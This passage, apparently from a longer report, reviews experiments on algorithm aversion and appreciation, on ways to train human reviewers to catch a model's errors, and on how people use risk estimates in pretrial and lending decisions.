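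People may also risk some very bad forecasts for a better chance of a very good one. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, later research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti supports this explanation, especially where outcomes are hard to predict. The explanation does not fit the airline experiment well, because people in every group thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right.

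Two designs could separate aversion from reasonable updating more clearly. In one, everybody sees the model make the same error, but half have read that it was right in 450 of 500 test cases and half that nobody has tested it. Reasonable people would lose much more confidence in the untested model, whereas people who dislike any visible error would lose about as much in both. In the other, everybody sees the same predictions, errors and test record, but half read that they came from a model and half that they came from a person. If people give up on the model sooner than on the person, the evidence of accuracy cannot explain the difference, though they may still believe that a person would learn from the mistake.

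### Why some experiments find the opposite

Other experiments have found algorithm appreciation, a preference for algorithms over people. To reconcile the two results, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled the research on people's preferences between AI and humans. MIT's *How we really judge AI* puts the total at 163 studies. They concluded that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. Otherwise people preferred the human, by half a standard deviation on average. Reviewers who think each defendant needs individual attention may therefore resist a model even if they accept that it is accurate.

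Qin and colleagues also found that appreciation was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour, so a questionnaire may overstate how much reviewers will rely on a model. Appreciation was also stronger when separate groups of people responded to the AI and to the human than when the same people responded to both.

Logg and colleagues produced the best-known evidence of algorithm appreciation by giving people identical advice labelled as coming from either an algorithm or other people. Participants made a judgement, saw the advice, and then judged again. The weight of advice was higher for the algorithm in all three tasks: 0.45 against 0.30 for guessing someone's weight from a photograph, 0.37 against 0.21 for forecasting the popularity of songs, and 0.38 against 0.26 for predicting romantic attraction. A group of 119 researchers predicted the opposite result for the attraction experiment.

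These participants had seen no results, which probably explains most of the conflict. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people who knew nothing about anyone's past performance. Of those choosing between the algorithm and themselves, 66% chose the algorithm, compared with 54% of people in the same position in the 2015 experiment. Both results show that most people are willing to use a model before they see it err. In the 2026 experiments by Jones and colleagues, students likewise followed a chat assistant readily until outcomes showed that it was wrong. But in a 1999 study by Dijkstra, which Logg and colleagues mention, people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it fail.

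People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on the alternative. When the alternative was another participant's forecast, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own forecast. People tend to give too little weight to any advice, so when they give little weight to an algorithm's advice, it may reflect confidence in themselves more than distrust of the algorithm.

For the same reason, people can show appreciation for an algorithm and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, advice from an algorithm that combined 314 people's estimates received an average weight of 0.34, while advice from one randomly chosen person received 0.24. Logg and colleagues calculate that the best weights would have been 1 for the algorithm and 0.5 for the person, so people underused the algorithm by more than they underused the person.

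Beliefs about the task also affect the result. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, also gave online participants identical advice labelled as human or AI, told both groups that its source was 80% accurate, and gave no feedback on individual answers. People changed their answers more often for AI advice when dating paintings, recognising cities and predicting income, but more often for human advice when spotting sarcasm. These preferences matched their beliefs, since about two thirds thought AI would do better at the first three tasks and 80% thought humans would do better at sarcasm. Once people decided to use advice, they used it in much the same way whatever its source.

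Experience with the task may make people harder to persuade. Logg and colleagues compared 301 Mechanical Turk workers with 70 American national security professionals, who made forecasts more often in their jobs. The professionals gave little weight to advice, whether it came from an algorithm or from other people. When it came from an algorithm, their forecasts of business and political events were less accurate than the workers'. The two groups differed in many other ways, but reviewers of defendants are more like the professionals. They have their own experience to weigh against the model's prediction, and many will eventually see it err.

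### Letting people adjust the forecasts

A remedy for aversion, like a high stated accuracy, can make final decisions more accurate while reducing the share of errors that reviewers catch. The best-documented remedy gives people some control over the forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict how high-school students would rank on a mathematics test, using either their own forecasts or a model's. Some could only use the model's forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them within limits. An earlier draft by Dietvorst and colleagues describes a similar experiment with the airline task. The table shows how many people chose the model.

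| Task and participants | No changes allowed | Limited changes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores, 288 people in a university laboratory | 32% | 76% if they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles; 73% if they could change 10 of 20 forecasts freely |
| Test scores, 816 Mechanical Turk workers | 47% | 71% with a limit of 10 percentiles; 71% with 5; 68% with 2 |
| Airline passengers, 1,040 Mechanical Turk workers | 47% | 75% if they could move each forecast by up to 5 places; 77% if they could change 10 of 20 forecasts freely |

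People who could adjust the model's test-score forecasts made smaller errors on average than people who could not, because they used the model more, not because they corrected it. The model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, so moving each forecast by at most 2 percentiles could reduce the average error to 15.5 at best. Participants with this limit who chose the model moved its forecasts by an average of 1.3 percentiles.

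More freedom to change forecasts gave people more chance to correct large errors, but also to make good forecasts worse. In the airline experiment, people who could change 10 forecasts freely were no more accurate than people who could change none, although far more of them used the model. People who could move forecasts by up to 5 places did slightly better than those who could change none, but the difference could be due to chance. Dietvorst and colleagues also cite several older studies in which people's adjustments often made an algorithm's forecasts worse.

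In another test-score experiment, 818 Mechanical Turk workers made ten forecasts and learned how they had done before choosing a method for ten more. Being able to adjust the model made them more satisfied with the process, more likely to think the model was better than they were, and more likely to use it again. Those whose adjustments had been limited were also more accurate later than those who could adjust freely. Letting people adjust a good model may therefore help keep them using it after they learn that it errs.

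Letting reviewers make small adjustments can satisfy their wish for control but leave every serious error in place, which is a problem if they are supposed to be a safeguard. If a model predicts reoffending whenever its risk estimate is above 50%, and reviewers may move the estimate by up to 2 points, they can reverse only predictions based on estimates between 48% and 52%, which are the least certain ones anyway. A cap on overrides has a similar drawback. If 4 of 20 predictions are wrong and reviewers may override only 2, even a perfect reviewer can correct at most half the errors.

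Many reviewers can already override any prediction, so they do not face the all-or-nothing choice that discouraged people from using the model in these experiments. One group in the laboratory experiment likewise saw every forecast and could change it as much as they liked. They too were more accurate than people who had to accept or reject the model as a whole. An organisation that already lets reviewers override freely therefore has less reason to expect this remedy to help.

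### Warnings, comparisons and promises of improvement

Warning people that a model will make mistakes should make the mistakes less surprising. Everyone in the adjustment experiments read the model's average error before choosing, so there was no unwarned group to compare them with. The airline task allows a rough comparison across experiments. Among Mechanical Turk workers who had read that the model was off by 4.3 places on average and who could not change its forecasts, 47% chose it. In the 2015 experiment, 54% of people with no information about the model's performance chose it, as did 42% to 44% of those who had seen its errors. This is weak evidence because the bonuses and the number of forecasts at stake also differed, but a warning may put people off almost as much as seeing the errors.

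The wording of the warning could make a difference. People who are told that a model's average error is 4.3 places learn that it is imperfect, but not how many cases the average is based on or whether they would do better themselves. In the earlier example, a single error was nearly irrelevant because the model had been tested on 500 cases. A warning that explained this would give reviewers a reason not to overreact. Like any stated accuracy, it would not help them decide which prediction to override.

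Showing people's errors beside the model's does not reliably prevent aversion to the model. In Dietvorst and colleagues' airline experiment, participants who saw both sets of forecasts one by one were the least likely to choose the model, although its errors were about half as large as the people's. In Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiments, people followed the model more often after seeing its accuracy and their own as percentages. A summary may work better because it makes the model's advantage clear without drawing attention to each mistake. The results could also differ because the speed-dating participants could accept some predictions and reject others.

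An organisation could combine the warning with the comparison: "In a test on 500 people, the model was wrong about 50 and reviewers working alone were wrong about 150. You will probably see about two errors in your first 20 cases." This wording is based on airline forecasts from 2015 and speed-dating predictions from 2019, both made by Mechanical Turk workers, so the organisation should first try it on some of its own reviewers. It should compare them with reviewers who did not see the message, measuring how often each group catches the model's errors and how often it overrides correct predictions. If both rates are lower among those who saw the message, it has mainly made people follow the model more.

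People may also abandon a model because they think it will keep making the same mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants rated themselves better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, but rated the model better at weighing information consistently. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven studies that consumers avoided algorithmic advice partly because they assumed that algorithms, unlike people, cannot learn from mistakes. Pointing out that an algorithm can learn is one way to reduce this aversion.

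That remedy, too, concerns whether people accept advice, not whether they notice when it is wrong. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) pools 32 experimental studies of interventions against algorithm aversion, and these also concern acceptance. Telling reviewers that the model learns could reduce error detection if they assume that it has already corrected its old mistakes. The message would also be untrue of a model that stays the same until its developers retrain it. For such a model, the organisation could report the measured accuracy of the old and new versions on the same test cases after each update. Reviewers would then know how much the model had improved and how many errors they should still expect.

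## Teaching reviewers which cases the model gets wrong

Reviewers who know that a model will make about two errors in 20 cases still don't know which predictions to override. They also have to learn which kinds of cases the model gets wrong. In experiments, people learned this when the errors followed a simple, consistent rule and they were told every outcome immediately. Under harder conditions, most training either changed how often people followed the model overall or improved their own judgement without teaching them where the model was weak.

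Suppose a model is right about 800 of 1,000 defendants. The 1,000 include 120 who are under 21 and have no adult convictions, and the model is right about only 66 (55%) of these. Reviewers working alone are right about 78 of the 120 (65%), and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. The table starts with a reviewer who overrides a random tenth of all predictions, then shows two ways training could change this. The reviewer might learn to rely on their own judgement for the 120 young defendants and treat everyone else as before. Or they might become more suspicious of the model and override a random quarter of all predictions.

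| | Wrong predictions overridden (of 200) | Correct predictions overridden (of 800) | Correct final decisions (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 80 | 740 |
| Learned the weak group | 50 | 97 | 753 |
| More suspicious of everything | 50 | 200 | 650 |

Both kinds of training raise the error detection rate from 10% to 25%, but making reviewers more suspicious in general also leads to 90 more wrong decisions than no training. An organisation that measured only the detection rate would think both had worked equally well.

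To decide case by case whether to trust the model, a reviewer needs a sign that the model is weak in a given case, such as the defendant's age or a low confidence score. The reviewer also needs to know how accurate they themselves are in such cases, because knowing where the model is weak helps only if the reviewer does better there.

### Learning a pattern of errors

In their 2019 paper *Beyond Accuracy*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether people can learn where an AI fails. They call the line between the cases a model gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. The 2025 work on confidence scores mentioned earlier is a different paper with the same main title.

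Mechanical Turk workers played a game in which objects of different shapes, colours and sizes passed along an assembly line. An AI called Marvin classified each object as defective or not. Workers could accept Marvin's answer, which earned 4 cents if right and cost 16 cents if wrong, or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting was therefore worthwhile only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers decided at random which objects counted as defective, so workers could not judge the objects themselves. They could earn money only by working out when Marvin was wrong, and they learned the result after every object.

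One worker's record shows how they learned that the model, Marvin, was wrong about every small circle. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on those, but kept accepting its answers on small blue circles and kept losing money. The worker then learned that Marvin was wrong about the blue ones too, made one more mistake on a red one, and after that seems to have realised that colour was irrelevant. Most of the worker's mistakes came before round 45.

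Simple error patterns were easier to learn. Workers earned more when Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares, than when it failed on two kinds, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more visible features, which gave workers more possible patterns to consider.

Bansal and colleagues also varied how consistent the errors were. In three versions, Marvin was always right outside the pattern and was wrong for 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects inside it. In all three, the share of workers who made the best choice rose over time towards 100%, although less consistent errors made the pattern harder to learn. In a fourth version, where Marvin was wrong for 85% of the objects inside the pattern and 15% of those outside it, the share stayed close to 50%.

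The payments may explain part of that last result. When Marvin was right 85% of the time outside the pattern, accepting its answer earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, so even a worker who had learned the pattern perfectly would have gained little by accepting.

These results are only a rough guide. Each version had 25 workers, and Bansal and colleagues did not report significance tests. They also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless answers, which may have removed people who tried to learn the pattern and failed. Because the compute button was always right, workers never had to consider whether their own judgement was better than Marvin's.

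The fourth version most resembles predicting whether someone will reoffend. Chance affects such outcomes, so a model will be wrong about some people of every kind. A reviewer may also lack a fact that would explain why the model failed in one case and not in a similar one. Reviewers therefore probably cannot learn much from their own cases about which groups the model gets wrong more often, even if the outcomes arrive quickly. An organisation with thousands of outcomes can more easily find the pattern and tell reviewers about it.

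### Noticing an unusual case

A reviewer could sometimes tell from the case itself that a prediction is likely to be wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested whether people do so. Across four experiments, 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States estimated apartment prices, most with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions.

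The model's formula added $350,000 for every bathroom. This worked for ordinary New York apartments, but not for one with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. In the first two experiments, people who saw the formula corrected the model's inflated price for this apartment less than people who saw only the prediction. The researchers had expected the opposite, since the formula showed how much the model was adding for the bathrooms.

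In the first experiment, people with a model were off by an average of $232,000 to $248,000 on ordinary apartments, compared with $331,000 for people without one. But people with a model made larger errors than people without one on an unusual apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model overpriced.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the apartment's details. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those shown the formula no longer did worse at correcting the model. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested this explanation more directly. Half of them saw a message marking the unusual apartments as possible outliers. The table shows people's average estimates. The model overpriced both apartments, so a lower estimate is a larger correction.

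| Apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms | Formula shown, no message | Formula shown, message | Prediction only, no message | Prediction only, message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet | $1.43m | $1.27m | $1.32m | $1.27m |
| 350 square feet | $1.03m | $0.89m | $0.92m | $0.84m |

When shown the message, people corrected the model about as much whether or not they saw the formula. This is the clearest evidence in this section that a display can draw attention to a model's errors. But the researchers invented both apartments, so there were no real prices to check the corrected estimates against. They also put the message only on apartments that the model had badly overpriced, so the experiment did not test whether it would also make people reject good predictions.

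An organisation doesn't know in advance which predictions are wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect cases unlike the rest. The original model's predictions will be correct in many of the flagged cases. An 80-year-old defendant may be unlike almost everyone in the training data, yet the prediction that he will not reoffend may be correct. Before using such a flag, the organisation should measure how accurate the model and its reviewers are in flagged cases.

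Reviewers could also be given a brief lesson on how a model's accuracy can differ between kinds of data. Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin found that such a lesson reduced over-reliance on the model for cases unlike its training data, according to *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023). This does not prove that people learned to recognize those cases, because over-reliance would also fall if they trusted the model less on every case.

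### Tutorials and debugging

In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tested whether people could learn a model's patterns before using them. In each of three experiments, 480 Mechanical Turk workers tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones. In the first, some people read guidelines, such as that genuine reviews contain more about a room's size and layout. Others guessed whether each of ten example reviews was genuine, then saw the right answer, the model's prediction and the words that most influenced it. Some did both, and a comparison group had no training. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help.

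People who had a tutorial were right about 60% of the time. They did better than the comparison group, but the difference was statistically significant only for tutorials that used guidelines or randomly picked examples. Examples picked by two algorithms, one covering the model's most important words and the other repeating them at intervals, did no better than random ones. In the second experiment, everyone had a tutorial, and people who also saw coloured highlights on the new reviews were right about 70% of the time, compared with 86% for the model alone.

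These tutorials taught people what the model based its predictions on, but not which cases it got wrong. The model had classified all ten example reviews correctly, so nobody saw it make a mistake during the tutorial. Lai and colleagues measured how often people's final answers were right, but not how many of the model's wrong predictions people overrode.

In the second experiment, 26 of the 320 people who saw coloured highlights (8%) beat the model on their 20 reviews. Luck could explain most of this, so it is weak evidence that some people had learned to correct the model. A judge who is right 70% of the time will beat one who is right 86% of the time on about 7% of sets of 20 reviews, if their mistakes are unrelated.

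A better tutorial might explain why a pattern works. The model treated the word "Chicago" as a sign of an invented review, because people who imagine a stay in a Chicago hotel tend to name the city rather than specific places. Someone who knows this can see that the rule may fail for a New York hotel, because a real guest there might mention Chicago as a comparison. In preliminary interviews with 16 graduate students, all 12 who studied examples were confused about why particular words mattered, and 7 relied on memorising words or matching patterns. Lai and colleagues did not test whether explaining the reasons would help.

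He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, showed people a model's mistakes. Their 234 participants, recruited through Prolific, judged ten hotel reviews, first alone and then with an AI's answer and highlighted words. Most participants then did a debugging exercise with eight more reviews, in which they said whether the AI was right, corrected its highlights and learned what they had missed. Finally, participants judged ten new reviews the same way as the first ten.

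The exercise was meant to teach people when to trust the AI, but the accuracy of their final answers fell from 67% before the exercise to 63% after. The table shows how often people kept their own answer when they initially disagreed with the AI, averaged across everyone who did the exercise.

| | Before the exercise | After the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 64% | 61% |
| AI right | 62% | 70% |

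Before the exercise, people kept their own answer about equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. Afterwards, they rejected its correct advice more often, but rejected its wrong advice no more often than before. Most of the changes in reliance were not statistically significant, and tiredness may explain some of them. Still, nothing suggests that people had learned to pick out the AI's errors.

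The design of the exercise may have encouraged general suspicion. The AI was right in half of the debugging cases, compared with 80% of the cases before and after. The researchers chose this even split deliberately and did not tell people the AI's real accuracy. Acceptance of correct advice fell most, from 43% to 29%, among people who saw the AI's wrong answers first, although the order made no statistically significant difference overall. An organisation that shows reviewers extra errors in training should tell them how much rarer errors are in everyday work.

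### Knowing one's own accuracy

Reviewers who know where a model is weak still have to decide whether they can do better. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju tested how people's views of their own performance relate to their reliance on an AI. They gave 249 people on Prolific two sets of six multiple-choice logic questions, with an AI that was right on four of the six in each set. After each set, people estimated how many of their final answers had been right. The table shows the results for the first set.

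| Estimate of own score | Switch fraction | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 50% | 72% |
| Accurate | 53% | 61% |
| Too high | 32% | 45% |

People who overestimated their score switched to the AI's answer less often and got fewer questions right. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju conclude that an inflated view of one's own ability leads to under-reliance. But under-reliance could also cause the overestimate by lowering the score. Suppose two people both expect to get four questions right, and one loses a point by ignoring good advice. That person counts as having overestimated their score, although both started with the same view of themselves. Bad luck on six questions would have the same effect.

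Between the two sets, about half the participants worked through a four-question tutorial that gave the correct answers and explained why any wrong choice was wrong. The next table covers tutorial participants whose first estimates had been too high or too low.

| | Estimate too high: before | After | Estimate too low: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 46% | 51% | 73% | 55% |
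| Accepted correct advice after a wrong first answer | 24% | 36% | 68% | 45% |
| Kept a correct first answer against wrong advice | 29% | 52% | 72% | 30% |

The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy or reliance on the second set of questions between everyone who had the tutorial and everyone who didn't. The tutorial seemed to help people who had overrated themselves and harm people who had underrated themselves, but much of this pattern would probably have appeared without it, because of regression to the mean. People who scored higher than they expected on the first six questions were luckier than average, so they would tend to do worse on the next six, while people who scored lower than they expected would tend to do better.

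The tutorial also dealt with people's scores on a set of questions, whereas a reviewer has to decide whether to trust their own judgement in a single case. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma and colleagues compared three ways to match people's confidence in individual answers to their accuracy: prompting them to think the opposite of their answer, asking them to treat it as a bet, and giving them feedback on how well their confidence matched their accuracy. When people worked without an AI, thinking the opposite and feedback both brought confidence closer to accuracy. But people found thinking the opposite more demanding and liked it less.

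In a further experiment in the same 2024 paper, people whose confidence had been calibrated rejected correct AI advice less often and made better decisions than people without this help, but they followed wrong advice no less often. This makes sense because people who realise they are unsure have a reason to accept advice but no new information about whether it is wrong. Feedback on their own confidence is therefore a reasonable remedy for reviewers who override a good model too often. Reviewers who already follow the model too often need to learn which groups it is less accurate for.

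### Finding and teaching the weak groups

An organisation can use closed cases with known outcomes to find groups of cases that a model often gets wrong. An analyst can fit a decision tree, which splits cases by one recorded fact at a time, to predict whether the model was right or wrong. Bansal and colleagues mention that Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz used decision trees in 2018 to show developers where a model failed. A tree for reviewers should use only facts that reviewers can see, and the analyst should prefer groups defined by one or two facts, because workers in the assembly-line game learned simple patterns more easily.

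Some groups will look weak by chance, so the analyst should use half the cases to find groups where the model seems less accurate, and the other half to measure its accuracy for those groups. If the model's true accuracy is 80% for each of 20 groups of 50 people, the worst group will still typically show an accuracy of about 70%.

Next, reviewers should judge cases from each weak group without seeing the model's predictions, the same check an organisation should make before showing confidence scores. By the usual formula, it takes about 370 cases to tell a reviewer accuracy of 65% from a model accuracy of 55%. In the opening example, the weak group makes up 12% of defendants, so the organisation would need about 3,100 closed cases to find that many. If reviewers do no better than the model, the organisation could look for more information about those people or ask the developers to improve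 the model.

If reviewers do better, the organisation should tell them so and describe the group. *Are You Really Sure?* reports that Cabrera and colleagues tried descriptions of how an AI performs on particular kinds of cases, and that these helped people recognise its failures and rely on it more where it was accurate. For the young defendants in the example, the screen might show this message:

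"For people under 21 with no adult convictions, the model was right for 11 of every 20, and reviewers working alone were right for 13 of every 20. For everyone else, the model was right for about 5 of every 6."

The last sentence is meant to prevent general suspicion. The message should appear when reviewers open a case from the group, because they may not remember it from training. In Lai and colleagues' interviews, all four students who had only the guidelines said there were too many to remember. The outlier message in the apartment experiment also appeared next to the case. No experiment described here tested this exact wording, and both results come from people outside the jobs in question. The organisation should therefore try the message on some of its own reviewers first.

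For that trial, the organisation should pick new closed cases and randomly choose which reviewers see the message. It should compare how often the two sets of reviewers override wrong and correct predictions, separately for cases inside and outside the weak group. If the message works as intended, reviewers who see it will override more wrong predictions inside the group and behave much as before outside it. If they also override more correct predictions outside the group, they have become more suspicious of the model's predictions in general.

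A rise in the error detection rate inside the group from 10% to 40% is large enough to detect with about 30 judgements of wrong predictions from each set of reviewers. Detecting a rise in false overrides outside the group from 10% to 15% takes about 680 judgements of correct predictions from each set. Both numbers have to be larger if the same reviewers judge many cases. A small trial could therefore easily confirm that reviewers had learned about the weak group but miss an increase in general suspicion. In the example, that increase would make reviewers override about 37 more correct predictions per 1,000 cases, which would outweigh the benefit of the training.

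Even successful training leaves most errors in place. In the example, 146 of the model's 200 errors fall outside the weak group, and reviewers who learn about the group make only 13 more correct decisions per 1,000 cases. The benefit may also disappear when the model changes. Bansal and colleagues describe earlier work in which an update could make a model more accurate but worsen the results of people who worked with it, because the new version made mistakes in cases where they had learned to trust the old one. After each update, the organisation should search for weak groups again and correct the messages before reviewers use the new version.

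## Applying the findings to risk predictions about people

Many models that assess defendants or borrowers give a probability instead of a yes or no. If a model estimates a 30% risk of rearrest and police rearrest the defendant, the estimate was not necessarily wrong, because a correct estimate of 30% means that police will rearrest 3 of every 10 such people. Reviewers who judge each estimate by its outcome can therefore misjudge the model's accuracy. In the largest experiment described below, laypeople who learned the outcome of every case made worse estimates than those who learned none.

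### What counts as an error

Suppose a reviewer thinks a defendant's true risk is equally likely to be 30% or 50%. If police arrest the defendant again within two years, Bayes' rule raises the chance that 50% is correct to about 63%. If they don't, that chance falls to about 42%. Either way, the reviewer learns little. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, the reviewer would need outcomes for about 45 people with estimates of 30% to detect that their true rate is 50%, and about 170 to detect that it is 40%.

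An estimate can still be wrong in ways that matter. One is to fall on the wrong side of the threshold for a decision. Suppose a court orders close supervision when the expected harm of going without it is greater than the expected harm of supervising somebody needlessly. If supervision would prevent the offence, the threshold is

cost of needless supervision ÷ (cost of needless supervision + cost of a missed offence).

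If a missed offence is twice as bad as needless supervision, the threshold for supervising someone is a one-third risk of offending. Underestimating a person's risk by 15 percentage points then leads to the wrong decision if the true risk is 45% and the estimate is 30%, but doesn't change the decision if the true risk is 25% and the estimate is 10%.

Nobody can observe one person's true risk, so an organisation has to look for errors in groups. Suppose a model estimated a rearrest risk of about 30% for each of 200 defendants under 21, and police rearrested 90 of them. If the estimates were well calibrated, about 60 would have been rearrested, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 13. The model's estimates are therefore too low for this group.

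A model can also be well calibrated for a group but leave out a fact that matters for one member. If a defendant has moved into a nursing home since his arrest and the model uses only his age, charge and record, an estimate of 30% may be right for defendants who match him on those three things but far too high for him. A relevant fact that the model didn't use is the best reason for a reviewer to override an estimate. A reviewer who raises an estimate because of a long criminal record, which the model has already used, is probably counting the record twice.

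Under these definitions, an organisation should measure error detection by checking whether reviewers change estimates for the groups where the model is poorly calibrated, and whether those changes bring the estimates closer to the actual rates. Counting every arrest after a low estimate as an error would reward reviewers for luck.

### Why a low base rate makes accuracy misleading

The base rate is the share of people in a group who reoffend. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) used records from Broward County in which the base rate was 48% for rearrest for any crime but only 11% for a violent crime. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that American courts use, correctly predicted whether someone would be rearrested for a violent crime in 89% of cases. Predicting that nobody would be rearrested for a violent crime would have been right at least as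 often.

A low base rate can also make it hard to tell a useful model from a useless one. The table compares that rule with an invented model for 1,000 people, 110 of whom reoffend.

| | Predicts that nobody reoffends | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| People it predicts will reoffend | 0 | 60 |
| Of those, people who do reoffend | 0 | 30 |
| Reoffenders it misses | 110 | 80 |
| Correct predictions | 890 | 890 |
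| Accuracy | 89% | 89% |

A provider could truthfully declare an accuracy of 89% for either the model or a rule that predicts "no" for everybody. The organisation should therefore state the base rate and the rule's accuracy next to the model's own. It should also state what share of reoffenders the model identifies (27% here) and what share of the people it flags go on to reoffend (50%).

Researchers often evaluate probability estimates using the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person who does not reoffend, with ties counted as half. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. It depends only on the order of the estimates, so doubling all of them would leave it unchanged. It therefore has to appear with a calibration table, which compares the estimates with actual reoffending rates.

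Another useful figure is the share of reoffenders who are among the people with the highest estimates. In one of Lin and colleagues' data sets, 9% of people returned to prison, or 90 in every 1,000. A random half of 1,000 such people would include about 45 of those 90. The half that laypeople considered riskiest would include about 52, compared with about 67 for the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), another widely used risk tool, and 72 for the researchers' own statistical model. Accuracy barely reflected these differences because almost nobody had an estimated risk above 50%, so "no" was the best yes-or-no answer in nearly every case.

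These figures help an organisation choose a model, but a reviewer looking at a single estimate probably needs something simpler, such as "Of every 10 people with an estimate like this, 3 had a new arrest within two years."

### Outcome feedback on probability estimates

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested how outcome feedback affects people's estimates of risk. In March 2019, 1,156 Mechanical Turk workers estimated the risk that defendants awaiting trial would miss court or be arrested again. Another 732 participants estimated the risk that borrowers would default. Each participant judged 40 real cases, with or without a model's estimate, and gave each risk in steps of 10 percentage points. The models were well calibrated but not very good at ranking people by risk, with an AUC of 0.66 for defendants and 0.71 for borrowers.

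The researchers scored each estimate with the Brier score, in a version where higher is better:

score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the bad event happened and 0 if it did not. Participants earned $2 plus up to $2 according to their scores. The table shows average scores for the two comparison groups and the two groups that differed significantly from people who saw only the model's estimate. The last row follows from the base rates, which were 32% for the defendants and 26% for the borrowers.

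| | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Model's estimate shown | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Model's estimate shown, outcome after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| Own estimate first, then the model's | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |
| Answering 30% for everyone | 0.781 | 0.806 |

Outcome feedback removed nearly all the benefit of the model for defendants and about half of it for borrowers. People initially matched the model's estimate for 43% of defendants, but this fell to an average of 26% after the first outcome. They also gave extreme answers far more often, with the share of 0% estimates rising by a factor of 1.8 for defendants and 2.8 for borrowers. Green and Chen think people began to treat their own estimates as yes-or-no answers because the outcomes they saw were always yes or no.

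The scoring rule shows why this lowered scores. If a defendant's true risk is 30%, an estimate of 30% scores 0.91 when the predicted event doesn't occur and 0.51 when it does, for an average of 0.79. An estimate of 0% scores 1 in seven cases out of ten and 0 in the other three, for an average of 0.70. Someone who answers 0% therefore sees the answer confirmed most of the time but scores lower on average.

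Feedback also made estimates more extreme in Ahn and colleagues' experiments, but the average error fell slightly. This may be because their measure of error can favour exaggerated estimates, whereas the Brier score penalises them. Their participants also relied more on the model after feedback, while Green and Chen's matched it less often. The tasks and procedures differed in too many ways to explain why the results differed, but an organisation that assesses risk should not assume that showing reviewers outcomes case by case will bring their estimates closer to those of a good model.

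The last row of the table shows that somebody who answered 30% for every case, without reading any profiles, would have scored slightly better than the average person who had the model's estimate. The profiles also gave participants almost no opportunity to correct the model. Borrower profiles listed the same seven facts that the model used, and defendant profiles added only race and gender to the model's inputs, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the model. The experiment therefore could not test whether people override a model well when they know a relevant fact that it lacks.

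### Can people judge the model's accuracy and their own?

After the 40 cases, participants rated their confidence in their own decisions and the accuracy of the model. Neither rating was a useful guide to actual performance. In all ten groups that saw a model, people who felt more confident had lower scores or scores that were not significantly different. None of the groups rated the model higher when it had done better on the cases they saw, and three rated it lower.

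The result for the model is weaker evidence than it looks. Everyone in a task had the same model, and its score differed between participants only because each person saw a different random 40 of the 300 cases. Chance would typically move a score of 0.80 up or down by about 0.03. People who failed to notice these chance differences might well have noticed a model that was less accurate overall.

Green and Chen also tested whether people gave the model more weight on the predictions where it scored better. In most groups they did not, and in three of the defendant groups they gave it less weight on those predictions. But a 30% estimate later scores 0.91 if the predicted event does not happen and 0.51 if it does, so this test has the problem that Fok and Weld described with their two identical loan applications. A fairer test would measure whether people give the model less weight for groups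 where it is poorly calibrated.

Participants also used the model differently for Black and white defendants. When its estimate was higher than the average estimate of people without a model, participants who saw only the model's estimate moved 50% of the way towards it for Black defendants and 12% of the way for white defendants. Having participants make their own estimate before seeing the model's reduced this gap to 7 percentage points. With feedback, participants' final estimates were on average 1.3 points above the model's for Black defendants and 2.8 points below the model's for white defendants. Because the model was well calibrated, adjustments like these can create calibration errors. An organisation should check its reviewers' final estimates for each group as well as the model's.

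### Feedback and the base rate

Outcome feedback looks much more helpful in Lin and colleagues' experiments, in which 645 Mechanical Turk workers judged 50 people each without seeing any model. The experiments followed up *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018), which found that laypeople were about as accurate as COMPAS, at 62% against 65%. Participants in that earlier study learned after every answer whether it was right. Lin and colleagues randomly gave or withheld this feedback, and repeatedly told everyone the base rate. Their participants gave probabilities, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as a prediction of reoffending. The table gives the share of correct predictions, counting only the last ten answers for people who received feedback.

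| Outcome | Predicting "no" for everyone | COMPAS | People with feedback | People without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest (base rate 48%) | 52% | 65% | 64% | 62% |
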